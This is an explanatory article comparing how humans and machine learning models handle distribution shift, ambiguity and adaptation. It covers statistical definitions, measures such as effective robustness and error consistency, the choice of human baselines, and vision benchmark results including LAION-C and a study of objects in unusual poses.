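# How humans and machine learning systems compare in adapting to distribution shift and ambiguity

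## What are distribution shift, ambiguity and adaptation?

A machine learning system is a program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the system's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match the examples well enough. Such a system tends to work best on situations that resemble its training data. Much the same is true of people, who learn from limited experience and then have to act outside it. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learner trained on and those it now faces. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The term needs a separate definition for people, since nobody can list everything a person has seen.

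An input or request is ambiguous when it supports more than one reasonable interpretation. Even familiar inputs can be ambiguous. For example, "meet me at the bank" is unclear even to someone who has known both kinds of bank since childhood. Adaptation is improvement after a shift, through experience with the changed situation.

Whether something counts as a shift depends on what the learner has already seen. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of photographs with added blur or noise. These were out of distribution (OOD) for models trained only on a curated collection of clean images. Models trained on images from the web have already seen many blurry ones, so a high score on the same photographs no longer shows that they can handle unfamiliar images.

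### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians write X for the input and Y for the correct answer, or label. P(X) describes how often each input turns up, P(Y) how often each label does, and P(Y|X) how probable a label is given a particular input. The probability of meeting an input and a label together factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

As *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out, each of the standard shifts changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

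In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but what counts as a pedestrian doesn't change. A birdwatcher who learned the local species in a sunny garden has the same problem at dusk.

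Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model trained in August to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have it. By January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more patients have it. A doctor who moves from London to a region where malaria is common faces the same kind of shift. Each disease still causes its usual fever, but many more of the fevers are due to malaria.

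Concept shift changes P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same, so the same input calls for a different answer. A British visitor who orders chips in New York, for example, gets crisps. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so a translation system may need a different word in each region. The chapter calls concept shift much harder to fix in a principled way than the other two kinds of shift, and an extreme case shows why. If "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings overnight, the pictures would stay the same, so a learner could discover the swap only from new labels or from someone's explanation.

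Label shift can make a learner's answers less trustworthy even though its skill has not changed. For example, suppose 1,000 people take a medical test with 90% sensitivity (it comes out positive for 90% of the people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (negative for 90% of those who do not).

| | Half have the disease | A tenth have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 100 |
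| Correct positives | 450 | 90 |
| False positives | 50 | 90 |
| Share of positives that are right | 90% | 50% |
| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

The test makes errors at the same rate within each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed predictor. Its output depends on the disease only through the input, so if the distribution of inputs for each disease stays the same, the error rates for each disease do too. However, the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease has changed. P(Y|X) therefore usually changes under label shift too, and label shift is identified by P(X|Y) staying fixed.

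The same fact allows a correction. If π is the share of people with the disease, the share of positive results is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), or 0.1 + 0.8π. If 18% of a clinic's results are positive, the clinic can calculate that π is 0.1 without confirming any diagnoses, and that each positive result has a 50% chance of being correct. Lipton and colleagues extend this to many classes. Their method requires the label-shift assumption to hold and the training data to include examples of every class that appears later.

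Real cases rarely fit just one of these categories. Hodge and colleagues list a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK as an example of covariate shift, but the correct side of the road also changes, which is concept shift. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025), for example, uses "concept shift" for a change in P(X|Y).

Chen and Xia (2026) also identify a problem with the definition itself in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. If an input never occurred in training, the old P(Y|X) has no determinate value there, so nobody can say whether it has changed. For example, a model that learned to recognize cats from photographs and now sees cartoons of cats is a textbook case of covariate shift, but strictly speaking, the photographs didn't determine how cartoons should be labeled. Chen and Xia avoid this problem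 by pairing new inputs mostly with nearby old ones and measuring how much the labels differ across the pairs. This gives a usable number, but it depends on what counts as nearby.

### Robustness and adaptation

Robustness is how well performance holds up under a shift before any new learning. Majumdar describes a warehouse robot that keeps placing objects with the same low failure rate while the lighting, objects and background change. An observer who recorded only its successes and failures would not know that conditions had changed.

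A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of examples since the change, shows how robustness differs from adaptation. Suppose one learner starts at 80% and stays there, while a second starts at 40%, gains one percentage point with every example, and levels off at 95%. The first is more robust but does not adapt, whereas the second is fragile but adapts well. The second reaches 80% at the 41st example, but because of its early mistakes, it needs about a hundred examples to match the first learner's total number of correct answers.

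Which of the two learners handles change better therefore depends on the length of the test, because the first scores higher over ten items and the second scores higher over a thousand. The size of the improvement isn't enough to compare them either, since a learner that starts low has more room to improve. A comparison needs both the starting level and the rate of improvement, and a single average over the whole test doesn't show either of them.

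### Ambiguity, noise and ignorance

A learner may be unsure about an input because it has several valid readings (ambiguity), because information has been lost (noise), or because the learner lacks a fact (ignorance). All three can occur in one photograph. Suppose a viewer has to decide whether a blurred picture of a woman in a white coat shows a physician. The blur is noise that has made the name on her badge illegible, and the viewer could not recover the letters by knowing more. Her coat also has a coloured collar, which marks the wearer's profession at this hospital. A viewer who doesn't know the colour code is ignorant of something any colleague could explain. If the woman qualified in medicine but does only laboratory research, the question is also ambiguous, because some people use "physician" for anyone with the qualification and others only for those who treat patients. Both answers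 are then valid, and a sharper picture would not settle the question.

Noise, ignorance and ambiguity therefore need different remedies. A better camera can reduce noise, a fact can remedy ignorance, and asking the questioner what they meant can resolve ambiguity. Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) draw a similar division in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, tracing disagreements among people labelling images to the picture, the rater's background and the definition of the task. In one of their example pictures, most raters could not tell whether the people in white coats were physicians.

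The technical literature mostly divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which more information cannot reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, which it can. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data will improve on a forecast of 50% heads. But *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could do better than chance, so whether the uncertainty is reducible depends on how one models the toss.

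Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. In a version of their example, a learner knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, which puts it at its maximum here. Another measures it by how many hypotheses remain, which puts it close to zero.

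They also argue that requests to a chatbot fit neither category. For example, the answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. One follow-up question can remove this uncertainty, but more training cannot, because only the user knows which country they mean. That seems a good reason to treat ambiguity as a separate category.

Noise can create ambiguity, and it does so unevenly. When *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) reduced the resolution of all its clothing pictures by the same amount, some kinds of garment became easy to confuse, while T-shirts and sneakers remained easy to recognise. A failure caused by noise can also look like ignorance. *Set-valued classification* (2021) describes botanists who can name a plant in the field but may fail to name it from a smartphone photograph. In decision theory, "ambiguity" has a different meaning, which *Free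 Energy Heuristics* (2026) defines as not knowing which of several probability distributions applies.

### How models adapt, and how people do

The quickest way for a language model to adapt is in-context learning, in which the user puts examples or instructions into the model's current input, its context. These change the model's activity while it processes that input but leave its weights unchanged. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a prompt that pairs "strawberry" with "red" and "banana" with "yellow" and ends with "plum". Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, use the term "context gap" for the difference between a model's performance with the added material and without it. When the gap is large, deleting the material removes most of the benefit.

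Fine-tuning is further training on data from the new situation. It compares the model's output with the desired output, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The model then keeps what it learned without needing a reminder in the input. Fine-tuning can also damage older abilities, because they depend on the same weights. According to *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), language models often fail to learn skills one after another without overwriting earlier ones.

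Test-time training updates a model's weights during use, by training on the problem the model has to solve. Given a puzzle with three worked examples, a system might generate variants of the examples, train on them briefly, answer the puzzle and then restore its old weights. This provides some of the power of fine-tuning for a single problem, but requires extra computing for each one.

The fourth route is the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls. A harness can save notes to a file, or summarise a long conversation when the context fills up, and feed the text back in later. The model then uses this text through in-context learning, so only the text lasts, and it can lose detail. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major platforms rely on such workarounds and do not update weights for individual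 users. In the paper's test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, answered 90% of questions about a conversation from the full text and 37% after three rounds of summary and new work.

People have rough counterparts to all of this. They recalibrate quickly, as when a new pair of glasses stops feeling strange. They also practise, reason explicitly about what has changed, and write things down. Russin and colleagues contrast the thousands of hours it takes to master the violin with the moment when an expert violinist picks up a mandolin and infers how its strings are tuned. They compare the slow learning to changes in a network's weights and the fast learning to in-context learning. Like people, their networks learned better from grouped examples when there was a simple rule and from shuffled examples when there wasn't. But the networks benefited from grouping because the researchers had first trained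 them on grouped tasks, so the similarity is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) extends the comparison to sleep, when the brain replays recent memories and gradually stores them for the long term, much as fine-tuning moves new material into a model's weights.

The parallel fails in several places. In-context learning is the counterpart of both recalibration and explicit reasoning, which are quite different in people, who adjust to new glasses without reasoning about them. A person who works out a rule in the morning usually remembers some of it by the evening, whereas a model with fixed weights and no notes retains none of it. People who consult their own notes also often remember writing them, which helps them fill in gaps. Test-time training perhaps has the weakest human counterpart. A pianist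 may rehearse a difficult bar just before playing it, but cannot return to the exact state they were in before rehearsing, so an experimenter who wants to repeat the test needs a different pianist.

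## How can people and models be compared fairly?

The simplest way to compare people and models is to give them the same items and count the correct answers. With distorted images, researchers usually repeat the test at several strengths of distortion and plot accuracy at each one. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues did this for distortions such as noise, blur and low contrast in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Their observers chose from 16 categories, so guessing alone gives about 6% accuracy. When accuracy drops to that level, the observer can no longer make out the object.

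When a study reports only average accuracy across several distortion strengths, the choice of strengths can affect whether people or models score higher. Suppose a person scores 94%, 88%, 70% and 40% on images at four increasing strengths, and a model scores 98%, 92%, 50% and 10%. The model leads by four points at each of the two milder strengths, but over all four the person averages 73% and the model 62.5%.

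A fair comparison also depends on whether the question is about skill or similarity. Geirhos and colleagues use one measure that squares the difference between human and model accuracy, so a model that beats people by ten points gets the same penalty as one that trails them by ten. That is sensible for someone looking for a model of human vision, but a buyer of a camera system would want to know whether the model did better or worse than people.

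### Effective robustness

Models that do well on ordinary images usually also do well on unusual ones, so accuracy under a shift partly reflects general skill. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that drops from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points, compared with five for the first.

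To separate the two qualities, they plotted 78 standard models by their accuracy on both tests and fitted a line, on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. The line gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is what the model achieves beyond that:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test

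If the line predicted 70% for the first model and 81% for the second, their effective robustness would be +5 and −5 points.

High effective robustness does not guarantee a useful model. Some models train on images that an adversary has altered slightly to mislead them. On one test of small changes between video frames, Taori and colleagues found that such models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among those with one common design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by an average of 8.5 points. It also lowered their ordinary accuracy, so the line predicted an even lower shifted accuracy than they achieved. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces.

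The prediction assumes that one ordinary test suits every model. That was reasonable when most image models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, but not for models trained on images from across the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore proposes predicting accuracy under shift from the combined results of several ordinary tests, which together cover the training data of all the models.

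CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned web images, shows why this matters. It had unusually high effective robustness, which the size of its training set does not explain. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that removing training images at random changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP models trained on different selections of images differed in effective robustness on sketches and other artistic renderings, but barely differed on natural photographs. A model may therefore score high on sketches only because it saw sketches in training, which is the same problem that motivated LAION-C.

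Nobody can choose an ordinary test that matches people's past experience, but a researcher can still measure how much their accuracy changes between two tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by closely following the original procedure, and models lost 11% to 14% in accuracy on it. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) found that trained people were about equally accurate on both sets. This is good evidence that the new photographs were not simply harder to recognise, but weaker evidence that people cope well with shifts, because a difference that matters to a model trained on one collection may not be a shift for a person.

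### Learning curves

A common summary of a learning curve is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a fixed level, such as 80% correct. This measure is easy to understand, but it makes a learner who starts at 79% look very fast.

Averages can mislead about how people learn. If each of ten people suddenly works out a rule and jumps from 50% to 100% accuracy, but at different moments, their average curve rises gradually. Someone who saw only that curve might conclude that each person learns gradually, and that a model with a sudden jump learns differently. Comparing the model's curve with each person's curve avoids this mistake.

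In a game, learners choose what to try next, so testers often count actions. Action efficiency, the measure used in benchmarks of unfamiliar games such as ARC-AGI-3, compares the number of actions a learner takes with a human baseline. Players score better if they work out what a button does without pressing it many times. But the measure doesn't count the thinking between actions. A model can match a person's action count while doing far more computation, because it considers thousands of possible moves before each step. Similarly, a person who stares at the screen for ten minutes can take the same number of actions as one who plays at once.

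### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on entirely different items. Error consistency measures how much they get the same items right and wrong, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this measure to compare human and machine vision, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

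Suppose two observers each classify 80% of the same 100 images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. In the example below, they agree on 84%.

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Total agreement | 68 | 84 |

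Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means that the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 means that they agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa for two equally accurate observers as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if the rest were independent. In the example, the 50 copied responses always agree and the other 50 agree 68% of the time, which adds 34 agreements for a total of 84.

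When Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to 160 images resembling line drawings, the average kappa was 0.32 between people and 0.55 between convolutional networks, which recognise images by combining small local patterns. Kappa between people and the networks was close to zero. This result describes an older generation of networks trained on ImageNet. Even a high kappa would not have shown that people and networks recognise objects in the same way, because different methods can fail on the same difficult images.

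The measure has a serious limitation when accuracies differ. If a person is right on 95% of images and a model on 60%, they must disagree on at least 35%, so their agreement can't exceed 65%. Chance alone would produce 59% agreement, so kappa can be at most 0.06/0.41, or about 0.15, however alike their failures are. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is zero whatever the other does. This favors comparisons between people, whose accuracies tend to be closer to each other than to a model's.

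Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 trials, the uncertainty in kappa can span 0.2, roughly the size of the human–machine gap in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 data. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. When they reanalysed the 2021 data, the gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between individual models did not. Some model rankings on leaderboards that measure resemblance to people may therefore be due to chance.

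Error consistency also does not account for which wrong answer each observer gives. If one observer calls a cat a dog and another calls it a chair, they count as agreeing, since both are wrong. Misclassification agreement instead measures whether observers choose the same wrong category on the items that both get wrong.

The direction of mistakes can differ too. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for one-way confusions, as when an observer often mistakes bears for dogs but rarely dogs for bears. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs and models in 54%, but the average imbalance in those pairs was more than three times as large for models. People's mistakes were spread thinly across categories, while the models tended to give the same few wrong answers. Three older networks showed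 this larger imbalance even though their accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

### Measuring shift by human difficulty

Most comparisons define a shift by the model's training data, which gives no common standard for models trained on different data and no standard at all for people. The strength settings of distortions do not provide a common standard either, because a 90-degree rotation and a reduction of contrast to 10% have no shared unit. Averaging over every strength mixes pictures that people recognise easily with pictures they can barely make out. At the greatest strengths, people and models may all be guessing, in which case agreement between them means little.

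A 2026 proposal addresses these four problems by defining the size of a shift as its effect on human accuracy. The researchers used the human responses from the 2021 experiment and treated each distortion at each strength as one condition. They converted human accuracy, a, to ln(a/(1 − a)), which gives more weight to changes near 100%, so a fall from 98% to 96% counts for almost nine times as much as a fall from 60% to 58%. They then measured how far human performance in each condition was from human performance on undistorted images, and used a statistical procedure to determine how many groups the conditions formed, which was four.

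The researchers compared people with 31 models from three families: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start; and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images and text. For each model, they averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the agreement among people.

| Difficulty range | Human performance | Models whose errors were most like people's |
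|---|---|---|
| Reference | At or near normal accuracy | Used as the baseline |
| Near-OOD | Moderate loss of accuracy | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far-OOD | Larger losses, which vary between distortions | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme-OOD | At or near guessing | Excluded |

Ranking the models on all the images together would have hidden this reversal. Convolutional networks' errors were fairly similar to people's under moderate distortion, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur or noise. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images, but their errors under moderate distortion were less like people's. People's errors almost always agreed better with other people's than with a model's.

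The convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so training data is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two families. The vision-language models were trained on other data, so their resemblance to people may not come from their design. All the models are several generations behind the leading systems of late 2026.

The scale is useful, but it measures how difficult an image is for people, not how unfamiliar it is. A familiar road can be hard to see in thick fog, and people can easily recognise a photograph turned on its side even though that view is unusual. Rotating photographs this way did not significantly reduce people's accuracy in these data, but it cut the accuracy of some adversarially trained models by 50% in the 2021 experiment. The scale makes that failure easy to see. However, it can hide machines'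 strengths, because it excludes images that people cannot recognise, and a model might recognise some of them.

### When does a gap reflect the test?

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in a particular situation. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. A baby who drops a toy may therefore know that it will fall but lack the control to hold on to it.

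Firestone draws three rules for fair tests from earlier experiments, one of which is to give machines human limitations. Tiny changes to an image can make a network mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. At least part of this difference arises because human eyes lose fine detail. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool the networks became visibly dog-like, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistake.

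Another rule is to give people the same limitations as the machine. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would normally describe the stripes and swirls, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. "Crossword puzzle" is a reasonable choice when the alternatives are "bagel" and "starfish". In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people who had to choose from such labels picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

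Sometimes a fair test needs different materials for people and models. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses when the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, and researchers took this as a sign that networks recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But the patches came from experiments on people. When other researchers selected patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly too. People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture, but this is a smaller difference than the one first claimed.

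A difference that remains after such adjustments is more convincing. Firestone cites the task of judging whether two shapes are the same. On one version, people needed six examples, whereas the best convolutional network in the study was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight, a restricted list of answers and unsuitable images could not explain the failure. The networks date from 2018, so the result is not evidence about the systems of 2026.

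An ingenious defender of any system can excuse each failure by blaming some feature of the test, so it helps to state in advance which adjustments would be fair and what result would count as a real gap. Actual performance also sometimes matters more than underlying competence. A driving system that fails to brake because its camera cannot see through rain may well have the competence to recognise pedestrians, but it still endangers them.

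### Choosing the human baseline

Researchers usually examine the machine's side of a comparison more closely than the human side. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes this imbalance and uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes how to test the people in such studies properly.

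Whether a model outperforms people can depend on whether it is compared with the average, median or best person. Suppose ten people try an unfamiliar game. Eight finish it, in 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 60 actions, and two give up. A model finishes in 34 actions.

| Human baseline | Actions | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | 20 | No |
| Median of those who finished | 32.5 | No |
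| Average of those who finished | 35.6 | Yes |
| Median of all ten, with failures ranked last | 37.5 | Yes |

Dropping the two people who gave up turns the model's win into a loss. If the model also sometimes fails, it would be unfair to drop the human failures and keep the model's. Another reason the best person is a difficult standard is that the best score tends to rise as more people take part. A tester who picks the best person separately for each game can create a combined record that no individual could match.

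The best person can still be the right standard, for example when a company is replacing specialists, although someone asking what most people can do needs the median. Telling apart ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include many dog breeds, takes specialised knowledge, and an untrained volunteer's errors would mostly show that they had never learned the names. Shankar and colleagues instead trained five people and compared models with the best of them. Only the newest models of 2020 matched that person overall.

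Viewing time also affects whether a comparison is fair. In the 2021 experiment, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further visual processing. Geirhos and colleagues wanted to compare the networks with the first rapid stage of human vision, since most of the networks processed an image in a single pass. They note that people might have done better with more time. A model that beats people under these conditions would not necessarily beat people who can look again, as a radiologist or a driver at a junction often can.

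The form of the answer can create disagreements too. As Firestone notes, two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might answer "man" and "marble" even though they see the same thing. A fixed list of answers removes that problem, but it also gives clues and excludes some correct answers. Free answers avoid both drawbacks, but someone then has to decide whether "kitten" counts as "cat". Clear instructions help with both formats. Practice needs the same care. If people complete twenty trial rounds before the test while a model gets one sentence of instructions, some of the human lead may come from the practice.

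Effort is harder to equalise. Geirhos and colleagues tested people in a darkened laboratory with calibrated screens because online volunteers may have poor screens or be doing something else. This meant that each experiment had few observers, which is a weak basis for claims about people in general. Pay also affects effort, since a fixed fee rewards finishing quickly and a bonus for correct answers makes it worth being careful. If a study reports neither the payment nor the time people spent, readers cannot tell whether mistakes came from inability or boredom.

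A fair comparison also depends on the memory and tools available to each side. A harness that saves notes, runs code and retries failed attempts can make a large difference to a model's results, so it is unfair to compare that model with a person who can't even take notes. Firestone gives the example of game-playing systems that had constant access to the full map and reacted faster than any human could. People and models need similar aids if the aim is to compare their abilities. When the aim is to choose between them for a job, each should have the tools it would normally use, and the result then describes the person or model together with those tools.

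### What counts as fast learning?

Even with a well-chosen baseline, people disagree about what it means for a model to learn quickly. On one view, only experience with the new task counts. If a model and a person both learn a rule from three examples, they are equally fast, regardless of how they became good at learning. We usually talk about people this way, and would say that a musician learned a song quickly even if they had been practising music for twenty years.

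The opposing view is that earlier experience should count too. A system that has trained on a wide range of puzzles may have already learned something very close to the new rule, in which case it uses the three examples only to identify which rule applies. For instance, the networks of Russin and colleagues benefited from grouped examples only because their earlier training had consisted of grouped tasks. It seems odd to call two learners equally efficient because they need the same three examples if one needed a thousand times as much preparation.

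Which learner needs fewer examples overall depends partly on how many tasks will follow. Suppose one learner trains on a million examples and then needs ten for each new task, while another has no preparation and needs 200 for each. After 100 tasks, the first has used 1,001,000 examples and the second 20,000. The first has used fewer in total only after about 5,300 tasks. A widely used model may reach that number quickly, and its developer can copy what it has learned to every user, whereas each new employee has to gain the experience again.

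Examples are also only one of the resources used to solve a task. A model might solve a puzzle from three examples by generating thousands of candidate answers or by test-time training. Counting only examples would rate it equal to a system that answers at once from the same three. Computing and human labour can both be measured in money, but prices can fall sharply without any change in how people or models learn.

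Someone who has to adapt a system to a new workplace next week needs to know how many examples it will require there and how much it will cost to run, since the earlier training is already paid for. But that training is central for a scientist asking whether people have a better way of learning. A model can therefore be a faster learner than a person when its earlier training is left out, and a slower one when it is counted.

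## Who recognises distorted and unusual images better?

In 2018, people were clearly better than machines at recognising distorted photographs. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three well-known convolutional networks on twelve kinds of distortion. They collected 82,880 human answers in a laboratory, with five or six people in most experiments. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair.

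Removing the colours or replacing them with false ones made little difference to people or the networks. People had a small lead when contrast was low and a larger one when the images were noisy, blurred or rotated. When the noise was strong, one network answered "bottle" to almost every picture, whereas people continued to use all 16 categories about equally often.

By 2021, much of this lead had gone. In a 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the twelve experiments, this time showing the same images to several people to compare errors image by image. They also added sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of images, and the researchers tested 52 models on the same sets.

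The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. In all five, fine surface detail is missing or misleading, so the viewer has to rely on overall shape, which people do more than networks. Averaged over all 17 sets, only two of the 52 models beat people: a vision transformer trained on 14 million images and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million. The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy, and all 24 standard networks, each trained on about a million images, did worse than people.

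The models also made mistakes on different images from people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts the error consistency between people in the 2021 experiments at about 0.39. CLIP came closest to that level, but no model reached it. More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people led, but not on the other 12. This may be partly because error consistency is capped when two accuracies are far apart. As a model improves, its accuracy moves closer to people's if it is behind them and further away if it is ahead. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), which used the answers from these experiments to build the scale of human difficulty, also found no model that reached the human level.

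### LAION-C

The older distortions stopped being a good test of unfamiliar images. The standard set, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Li and colleagues searched for these effects in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, and easily found similar pictures. They also used features from a CLIP model to measure each test set's statistical distance from LAION. ImageNet-C was about 40 units away, while their own new test set, LAION-C, was about 70 units away. Models also do well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a low score could mean that the new images are difficult rather than unfamiliar.

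LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, each at five strengths. The researchers applied them to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, which gave over 130,000 images. They set the strengths so that the mildest images were easy and the strongest reduced either people or a medium-sized vision transformer to guessing.

They then tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, had two seconds to pick a category, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The last column shows the best of the 18 models for which Li and colleagues list full results.

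| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image in short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Makes alternate squares lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
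| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Scatters small patches of other photographs over the image | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best person and the best model do about equally well on the first three distortions, and the model does much better on the other three. But people do better than every model at the highest strength of Vertical Lines.

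Li and colleagues mainly compare the best person with the best model. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the best person in each row is the best of about six, and the overall human best of 55.2% combines scores from different people. The models' advantage does not depend on this comparison. The most accurate single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. A related model, EVA02, beat the average person on every distortion. Its lead over the best people comes entirely from the last three rows. On the first three, EVA02 averaged 63.3% and the best people averaged 64.0%.

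General-purpose chatbots did less well. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person but below the best. On Mosaic and Glitched images, both scored below the average person.

The models may owe part of their large leads to background clues. At the greatest strength of Stickers, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use what remains of the background, though they did not test this. A model could, for example, correctly answer "boat" because it found a strip of water, without recognising the boat. The researchers also found that error consistency between people and models never rose much above 0.4, about the same range as in 2021. No two people saw the same images, so there is no figure for agreement between people on LAION-C to compare this with.

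When machines outperformed people in 2021, the people had seen each image only briefly, but participants in this experiment had 2.5 seconds, which was long enough to look at several parts of a picture.

### Unusual poses and viewing time

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rotated objects rather than adding distortions such as noise or stickers, giving views such as a chair seen from underneath. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object on a plain background, both upright and at random angles. The viewer chose between two names for each image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

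Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150. Flickering noise followed each image to interrupt visual processing. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit and took about two seconds per image.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
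| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
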